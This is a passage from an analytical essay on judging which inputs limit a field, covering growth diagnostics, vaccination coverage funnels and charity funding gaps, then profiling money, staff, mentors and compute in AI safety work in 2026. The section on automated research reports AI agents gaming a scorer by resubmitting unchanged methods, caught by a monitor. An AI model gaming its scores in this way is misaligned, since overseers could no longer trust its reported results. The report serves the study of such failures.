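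The diagnoses are also less decisive than the idea of a bottleneck implies. Leipziger and Zagha, in *Getting Out of the Rut*, write that effective growth strategies tackle the one or two most binding constraints. The 14 studies that Bhatt examined listed 79 constraints, 47 of them as binding, or more than three per country. One interviewee told Bhatt that "you could drive a truck through" many of them. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, complains that the method seldom produces priorities, because analysts can show that almost any issue is a major constraint in some context.

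What analysts can measure affects what they find. When MCC estimated the cost of blackouts, it could put a price on a bottling plant's lost production. The benefits of light for homework or household chores were harder to value, and an official told Bhatt that "we don't value them". Agriculture's share of spending fell from 22% to about 2%, while energy's rose to 39%. Bhatt attributes part of the change to the Obama administration's Power Africa programme, but argues that the method also detected rural shortages poorly. Assessors of a cause could similarly miss shortages of trust or good judgement, which have no price and leave few records.

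Politics affects the findings as well. The Center for Global Development reports that local political pressure influenced the diagnoses for El Salvador, the Philippines and Tanzania. None of McCulloch and Zileviciute's 55 studies named geography among the most binding constraints, though they covered Nepal and Afghanistan, which are mountainous and landlocked. This is probably because analysts were looking for problems a government could fix.

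Even a correct diagnosis goes out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for over a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues explain that growth had made its weak institutions more damaging, so they may have become the new bottleneck. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, notes that the method cannot predict such later constraints, and doubts that any method can. He also reports an objection by Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf that the method cannot handle cases where an input lacks both supply and demand. For example, a new research field with no specialists and no posts for them might need both, but there would be no high salaries or long-standing vacancies to indicate this.

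### Finding where a service loses people

Health planners have an easier task because they can often count the people a service fails at each step. In 1978, T. Tanahashi proposed measuring the coverage of a health service in five stages: whether it is available, whether people can reach it, whether they find it acceptable, whether they use it, and whether it works for those who do. In the early 2000s, UNICEF, the World Bank and the World Health Organization used this idea to build a planning tool called Marginal Budgeting for Bottlenecks.

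Planners using the tool choose a typical service, measure its coverage at each stage, and look for the steps with the largest losses. They then estimate what it would cost to reduce each loss and how many deaths that would prevent. These figures are for childhood vaccination in an imaginary country:

| Stage | Share of all children | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine available in the district | 90% | 90% |
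| Clinic within reach | 70% | 78% |
| Parents find the service acceptable | 65% | 93% |
| Child receives a first dose | 50% | 77% |
| Child receives every dose correctly | 30% | 60% |

The final 30% is the product of the five shares in the last column. If the country made vaccines available everywhere and nothing else changed, full coverage would rise from 30% to 33%. If it instead halved the losses at the last step, so that 80% of children who started the course completed it, coverage would rise to 40%. If the first improvement costs $1 million and the second $2 million, the first gains 3.3 percentage points per million dollars and the second gains 5, so the planner should start by improving course completion.

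Because the steps' success rates multiply, it can be better to partly improve two steps than to perfect one. If two steps each lose half the children who reach them, 25% get through both. Fixing one step completely raises this to 50%, but halving the losses at both raises it to 56%. Lippolis mentions that the economist Francisco Rodríguez raised this possibility as an objection to growth diagnostics, asking why a country should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two.

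The calculation assumes that each step would work equally well with more children. But a campaign that brings in many more families may overcrowd the clinics, so fewer children complete the course. The approach also needs a service with known steps and a countable result. It would suit a programme that trains scientists, from application to first job, but not the search for a new theory.

### What could one organisation do with more money?

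To assess a charity's room for more funding, GiveWell asks the narrower question of what extra donations would allow the charity to do that it could not do otherwise. GiveWell estimates how much money the charity has and expects to receive, lists what the charity would buy with more, and judges how far down the list the spending is still worthwhile.

For example, a charity might expect $3 million next year. It could spend $4 million on its main programme and another $2 million on opening in a new country. It has room for $3 million more, but only the first $1 million would go to the programme that made it attractive.

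How much more money an organisation can use well can differ from what the neglectedness of its problem would imply. In November 2013, GiveWell stopped recommending new donations to the Against Malaria Foundation. It still thought bed nets were an excellent use of money, but the charity had been slow to agree on large distributions and had not yet committed much of what it had raised. GiveWell recommended it again the following year. Malaria had not become less neglected, but the charity had too few agreements with partners, and donors could not supply those.

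Room for more funding covers only money, so it is of little use to a prospective employee. It also relies partly on what organisations say about themselves, and they have a reason to name the shortage that a funder can fix. Surveys of businesses suggest how large this bias could be. McCulloch and Zileviciute found that over a quarter of firms in sub-Saharan Africa called access to finance their biggest obstacle, more than chose any other. But only 12 of the 55 country studies identified expensive finance as a binding constraint, and only two of those were in Africa. MCC's own list of 30 diagnoses includes finance only twice.

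The gap may arise because firms complain about finance for bad projects as well as good ones, but the economists could also have missed a real shortage. Surveys can also understate a problem, because they leave out businesses that the problem prevented from opening. A funder can check an organisation's answer against its behaviour. A charity that says it needs money but has two years of reserves and three empty senior posts is probably short of people.

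### Estimating the effect of a programme or package

Someone with a particular project in mind can skip neglectedness and estimate the project's costs and benefits directly. MCC does this for most of its grants. The Center for Global Development gives the example of spending $5 million to train 5,000 farmers. MCC would approve this only if it expected the training to raise the farmers' combined incomes by at least $5 million over the programme's lifetime, or $1,000 per farmer, after discounting later income. The agency requires an expected return of at least 10% a year.

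An estimate like this should already allow for missing complements. If the farmers have no road to a market, the training will raise their incomes less. But the assessor has to notice that there is no road, and forecasts are often wrong. Nearly all of MCC's first agreements needed major changes by their midpoint because of delays, rising costs or early signs of failure. The agency also does not always follow its own estimates. It spent $142 million on roads in Burkina Faso with expected returns between −3.3% and 2.7%.

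Another option is to measure the neglectedness of solutions rather than problems. An EA Forum post, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, points out that the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people if one happens. Work on feeding people could be a good opportunity even though the problem as a whole is less neglected.

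Categories of solutions are as arbitrary as categories of inputs. One commenter works with aptamers, molecules that can be used to detect chemicals. A company that makes aptamer sensors has almost no competitors if the category is aptamer sensors, but a great many if it is chemical tests. Existing work is also easy to overlook. The post describes rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but another commenter replies that natural solutions are among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy.

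A third commenter argues that a cause is broad enough to aim for over five, ten or even twenty years, but that the best solution will usually have changed by then. Detailed estimates are therefore more useful for choosing this year's grant than for choosing what to study at university.

When inputs depend on one another, it may make sense to assess them as a package. In the field that studies infections in buildings, a funder could pay for everything an extra project needs. While the field has idle researchers, a review needs only one unit of money and one supervisor. The review produces 3 points of value for these 2 units, or 1.5 per unit, compared with 1.25 for a trial. But there are only enough idle researchers for two extra reviews. After that, the funder has to pay for researchers as well, and a review returns 0.6 per unit while a trial returns 0.83. A funder with $200,000 should therefore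 pay for a review, and one with $20 million should mostly pay for trials.

A complete package includes the complementary inputs, so it cannot create a new shortage within the project. But a funder may have to recruit the supervisors from other projects, and the estimate should then subtract what those projects lose.

### Choosing a method for the decision

More detailed methods are worth the extra effort when they could change the decision. A single total is still enough to narrow the list of causes at first, and the detailed methods can then be used to compare those that remain.

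| Decision | Method | Information needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing many causes | A single total, then weighted inputs for the closest candidates | Totals for all causes; amounts and ideal budget shares for a few | The first pass may exclude a cause with one severe shortage |
| Choosing a career | A resource profile, read for your own skills, plus the four tests | Vacancies, salaries, supervision and training times | The shortage may end before you finish training |
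| Making a grant to one organisation | Room for more funding and a cost-effectiveness estimate | Budgets, reserves, spending plans and past results | The organisation may blame money for another shortage |
| Making a grant large enough to change a field | An estimate for a complete package | What each project needs and where the staff would come from | Recruitment may damage other valuable work |
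| Expanding a service with known steps | Coverage at each step, with the cost of reducing each loss | Counts of people at every step | More users may overload a later step |
| Planning a field for several years | Diagnosis and rough shadow prices, repeated as the field grows | Several independent signs of shortage | Inputs without a price may be overlooked |

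## Which inputs are short in AI safety work in 2026?

Donors expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025, while the number of people working on it has probably grown by less than half. A single total would show only that the field is less neglected than it was. A resource profile lists money and people separately, so readers can check whether funding is growing faster than the number of people who could use it well.

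### The resource profile

The figures below for money, grantmaking staff and donated compute come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on November 1. The count of workers comes from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the figures for places and mentors at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones.

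| Input | Amount | Date and definition |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic money | About $570 million in 2025, and $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | November 2026; 13 funders, with some double counting |
| Workers | About 600 technical and 500 other | September 2025; full-time equivalents |
| Grantmaking staff | About 140 | November 2026; the same funders' staff for AI safety, including support staff |
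| Training places | About 120 | Summer 2026; one MATS cohort |
| Mentors | About 100 | Summer 2026; the same cohort |
| Donated compute | $50 million a year | October 2026; NVIDIA's five-year pledge to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents |
| Public and political attention | No agreed measure | |

Over half of the money expected in 2026 comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (helping people enter the field), and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Many of these grants run for several years, so the field will spend less in 2026 than funders commit that year. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68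 million over three. The money row leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The headcount could be too low or too high. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks it misses company staff and academics. A reader of McAleese's post who works at one of the listed centres replied that its 25 people cover a very broad range of topics in AI governance, ethics and the humanities. The count may therefore be too high for anyone interested mainly in the largest risks.

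McAleese counted 400 workers in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. If that growth continued while money tripled, money per worker roughly doubled in a year. In the CES function, the return to labour relative to money would then have doubled at an elasticity of 1, and risen more than fourfold at 0.5. Nobody has measured the elasticity for safety work, so the calculation shows little beyond the direction of the change.

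Attention is the hardest input to count, and it has been slow to bring in money. An earlier version of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in many new donors, and that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time.

### What organisations say they lack

Coefficient Giving says it lacks people to evaluate grants. In May, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main limit, although by then a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator.

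A new grantmaker who moves $30 million adds less than $30 million of value, because the funder would otherwise spend the money later. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a tenth, the grantmaker adds about $3 million. That is still far more than a salary, so a good grantmaker would have a high shadow price even on this cautious estimate.

Several readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was the problem. One, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, including METR and MATS. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have a funding gap because it wants funders other than Coefficient Giving, or because the extra spending falls below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may also lack the time to reconsider a group it funded recently or to reach one still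 in its queue. So some of these gaps come from a shortage of grantmakers and others from a shortage of money independent of Coefficient.

Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 workers by 50 grantmakers and thought 28 workers each seemed a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant people are those who could join the field if funded, and that helping to create an organisation takes far longer than renewing a grant. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* adds that funders give more willingly when someone can vet the projects. If so, more grantmakers would also bring in more money.

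Research organisations describe a different shortage, that of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations often could not take on promising juniors even when they had the money, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before quality suffers, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had room to grow but could not get permission to add staff.

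These are impressions from interviews, with no count of how many people gave each answer. MATS also has an interest in the result because it trains researchers and seeks donations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, also finds plenty of young technical researchers and too few senior people to mentor them. Some of the same organisations probably influenced both accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys would be.

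Policy work is also short of people who have both technical skill and knowledge of government. Interviewees told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates do not know how government institutions work, and that people learn much of this only by working in them. Political attention would be of limited use to a field without people who have both.

Funders and interviewees mention compute less often, though Coefficient Giving encourages its best grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. It awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. A group with a grant like that can rent chips, but according to MATS Research, nobody outside the leading AI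 companies can study how to build safety methods into those companies' production systems.

### Signs of shortage

Organisations' behaviour also points to shortages, though every sign in this table has another possible explanation. The details come from Muehlhauser, Manifund and MATS.

| What happened | Possible shortage | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving extended a May deadline for lack of applications, and often hires fewer grantmakers than planned | Grantmakers | Its standards may be too strict, and by mid-October it listed no open roles |
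| The grantmaking.ai fund gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, although reviewers endorsed 91 | Money for small projects | Reviewers may endorse projects that are only fairly good |
| About 600 people reached a late stage of selection for MATS's empirical work, and the whole programme has about 120 places | Mentors | Many may not have been strong enough |
| The Long-Term Future Fund made 20 grants in 2025, down from at least 100 a year, and closed in 2026 with about $3.7 million left | Grantmakers | Its managers partly blamed institutional friction |
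| Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from its three 2026 safety calls by November | Grantmakers | It may have decided without announcing |

The grantmaking.ai result is the clearest sign that some projects lack only money. If the 33 funded projects were all among the 91 that reviewers endorsed, the other 58 received nothing because the fund had run out. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost roughly $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of what funders expect to give in 2026.

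Funders also differ widely in how much money each staff member handles. Manifund's estimates for 2026 work out to $13 million per person at Coefficient Giving and $40 million at the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time employee. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million with three publicly named staff, or $83 million each. Small teams can evidently move a lot of money, which supports Muehlhauser's critics. However, nobody has compared the quality of the grants, and the OpenAI Foundation had not yet published the list of safety-related grants it was finalising in June.

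Some funders are working around the shortage of full-time grantmakers by using part-time ones. SFF relied on twelve part-time recommenders to allocate about $63 million in its main 2026 round. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened this year, has confirmed fifteen part-time evaluators and expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Hiring grantmakers from another funder does less to ease the shortage across the field. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt's website still lists no successor.

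Different parts of the field seem to be short of different inputs. Large funders lack grantmakers, research groups lack supervisors and some small applicants lack cash. A shortage of experienced people comes closest to affecting the whole field, because the same people can supervise juniors, judge grants and found organisations. It also partly explains the lack of grantmakers. Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving has hired people straight from university who became successful grantmakers, but it can take on only as many as its experienced managers have time for.

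### Donations after the Anthropic listing

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Resolution wrote that the listing and the OpenAI Foundation might soon bring an enormous inflow of donations, but it did not estimate the amount.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) models how much new money could reach the field. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support spending of $37–100 billion a year on all causes, and then adjusts for how easily owners can turn assets into cash, how fast they give and which causes they choose. If AI safety received 1% of the spending at the bottom of Ransohoff's range, it would get $370 million a year. At 5% it would get $1.85 billion, as much as all 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

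The listing makes Anthropic shares easier to value and sell, which is a reason to expect more money. The amount is uncertain because owners still decide how much to give, when and to what.

If the money does arrive, evaluators and senior researchers will probably become scarcer relative to funding. Coefficient Giving is already planning for the increase in funding, and argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. The new donations also can't replace every other kind. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Asia and Europe, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so donors independent of the industry would still be useful to it.

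### Research at four dollars an hour

AI agents can now do some safety research very cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

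Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The score was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They were also effective on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

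For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favored the agents, because they could keep the best of about 150 scored attempts while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the human ideas did not improve the results.

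An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time, though the chips cost extra.

The agents still depended on people to choose good tests. When the agents optimised for a single test, the gains did not generalise. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents did little to hide the cheating.

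In a later trial, agents built on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests the approach may also work on large models, at least for failures that someone already knows how to measure. For such failures, agents can do much of a junior researcher's work, and people who can design tests become more valuable.

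### Is judging research becoming the scarce input?

Much safety research can't be scored automatically, so somebody has to judge whether a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate proposals written by an AI model, then checked whether other models preferred the same ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

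Suppose the better proposal in each pair is worth 10 and the other is worth 2. Choosing at random yields 6 on average, following the model yields 6.8, and following a researcher yields about 8.2. The researcher's judgement therefore improves on random choice by about 2.7 times as much as the model's does.

Those percentages are rough, since each model's score has a margin of about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Human judgement was not very reliable either. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It reached 77% after discussion, on pairs where the raters felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the people nor the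 models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

Being good at other work does not seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

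AI does much better at another kind of judgement, choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed problem in AI research and lets it choose the experiments, while a separate AI writes the code. The score depends on how much computing time the model needs to match the best of at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as that expert, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' performance on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

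Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. The researchers in *TASTE* had to judge whether a project would matter for safety, which may stay unclear for years. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results. *rTaste* (2026), which asked agents to suggest cheap experiments based on a new paper, found them weaker at judging their own suggestions. A team of agents' suggestions were also not measurably better than a single agent's, so adding AI labour may not make up for the missing judgement.

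Extra research that nobody can judge might even do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that a model was safe. More ordinary work still needs human checking too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

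Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers spot badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it. The employers expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement.

Judging results is probably becoming the scarce input in research that has no reliable score, and this work will fall to senior people, who are already in short supply. In research that a test can score, AI may soon do most of the judging too. A field with both kinds of research could therefore have more results than it can check in one area and no shortage of judgement in another.

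### Advice for a donor, a researcher and a compute provider

On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, the money in the profile scores about 4.5 for 2025 and 3.5 for 2026. The 1,100 workers would score 5.9, but the rule is to use the lowest column, so the field gets 3.5. By that score, AI safety is about a third as neglected as it was in 2025.

The profile makes a donor's choice of recipient much more important. Adding money to Coefficient Giving's budget may only lengthen its queue. A donor with $100,000 could instead pay for three small projects of the kind reviewers endorsed but could not fund, or support an organisation that needs to rely less on its main funder. Funders other than Coefficient expect to give about $850 million in 2026, so independent money is over twice as neglected as the total implies. How much more good it does depends on its output elasticity. A donor with $100 million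 should start by paying for evaluators and experienced managers, because the existing ones could not handle that much money quickly.

A senior researcher should mostly ignore the fall in the single neglectedness score, because supervising juniors, evaluating grants and founding an organisation all require experience that the field cannot gain quickly. The outlook is more mixed for a new graduate. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity and decides in 12 days on average, so money may be easier to find than a mentor. A graduate should give more weight to good supervision than to salary, or first gain a skill that AI agents lack, such as experience in government.

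The value of $50 million of chips depends on the recipient's other inputs, even though they add as much to the total as $50 million in cash. They are worth less than that to a group that can already rent chips and has nobody free to run more experiments, and more to a group with good tests, since AI agents can turn compute into research. But $1 million would pay the model costs of about 1,000 runs like those of Chen and colleagues, and a researcher who spent one working day checking the winning method from each would need more than four years. A compute provider should therefore offer money for reviewers along with compute. If it also develops frontier models, it could let outside researchers study them before release, which a grant usually cannot buy.
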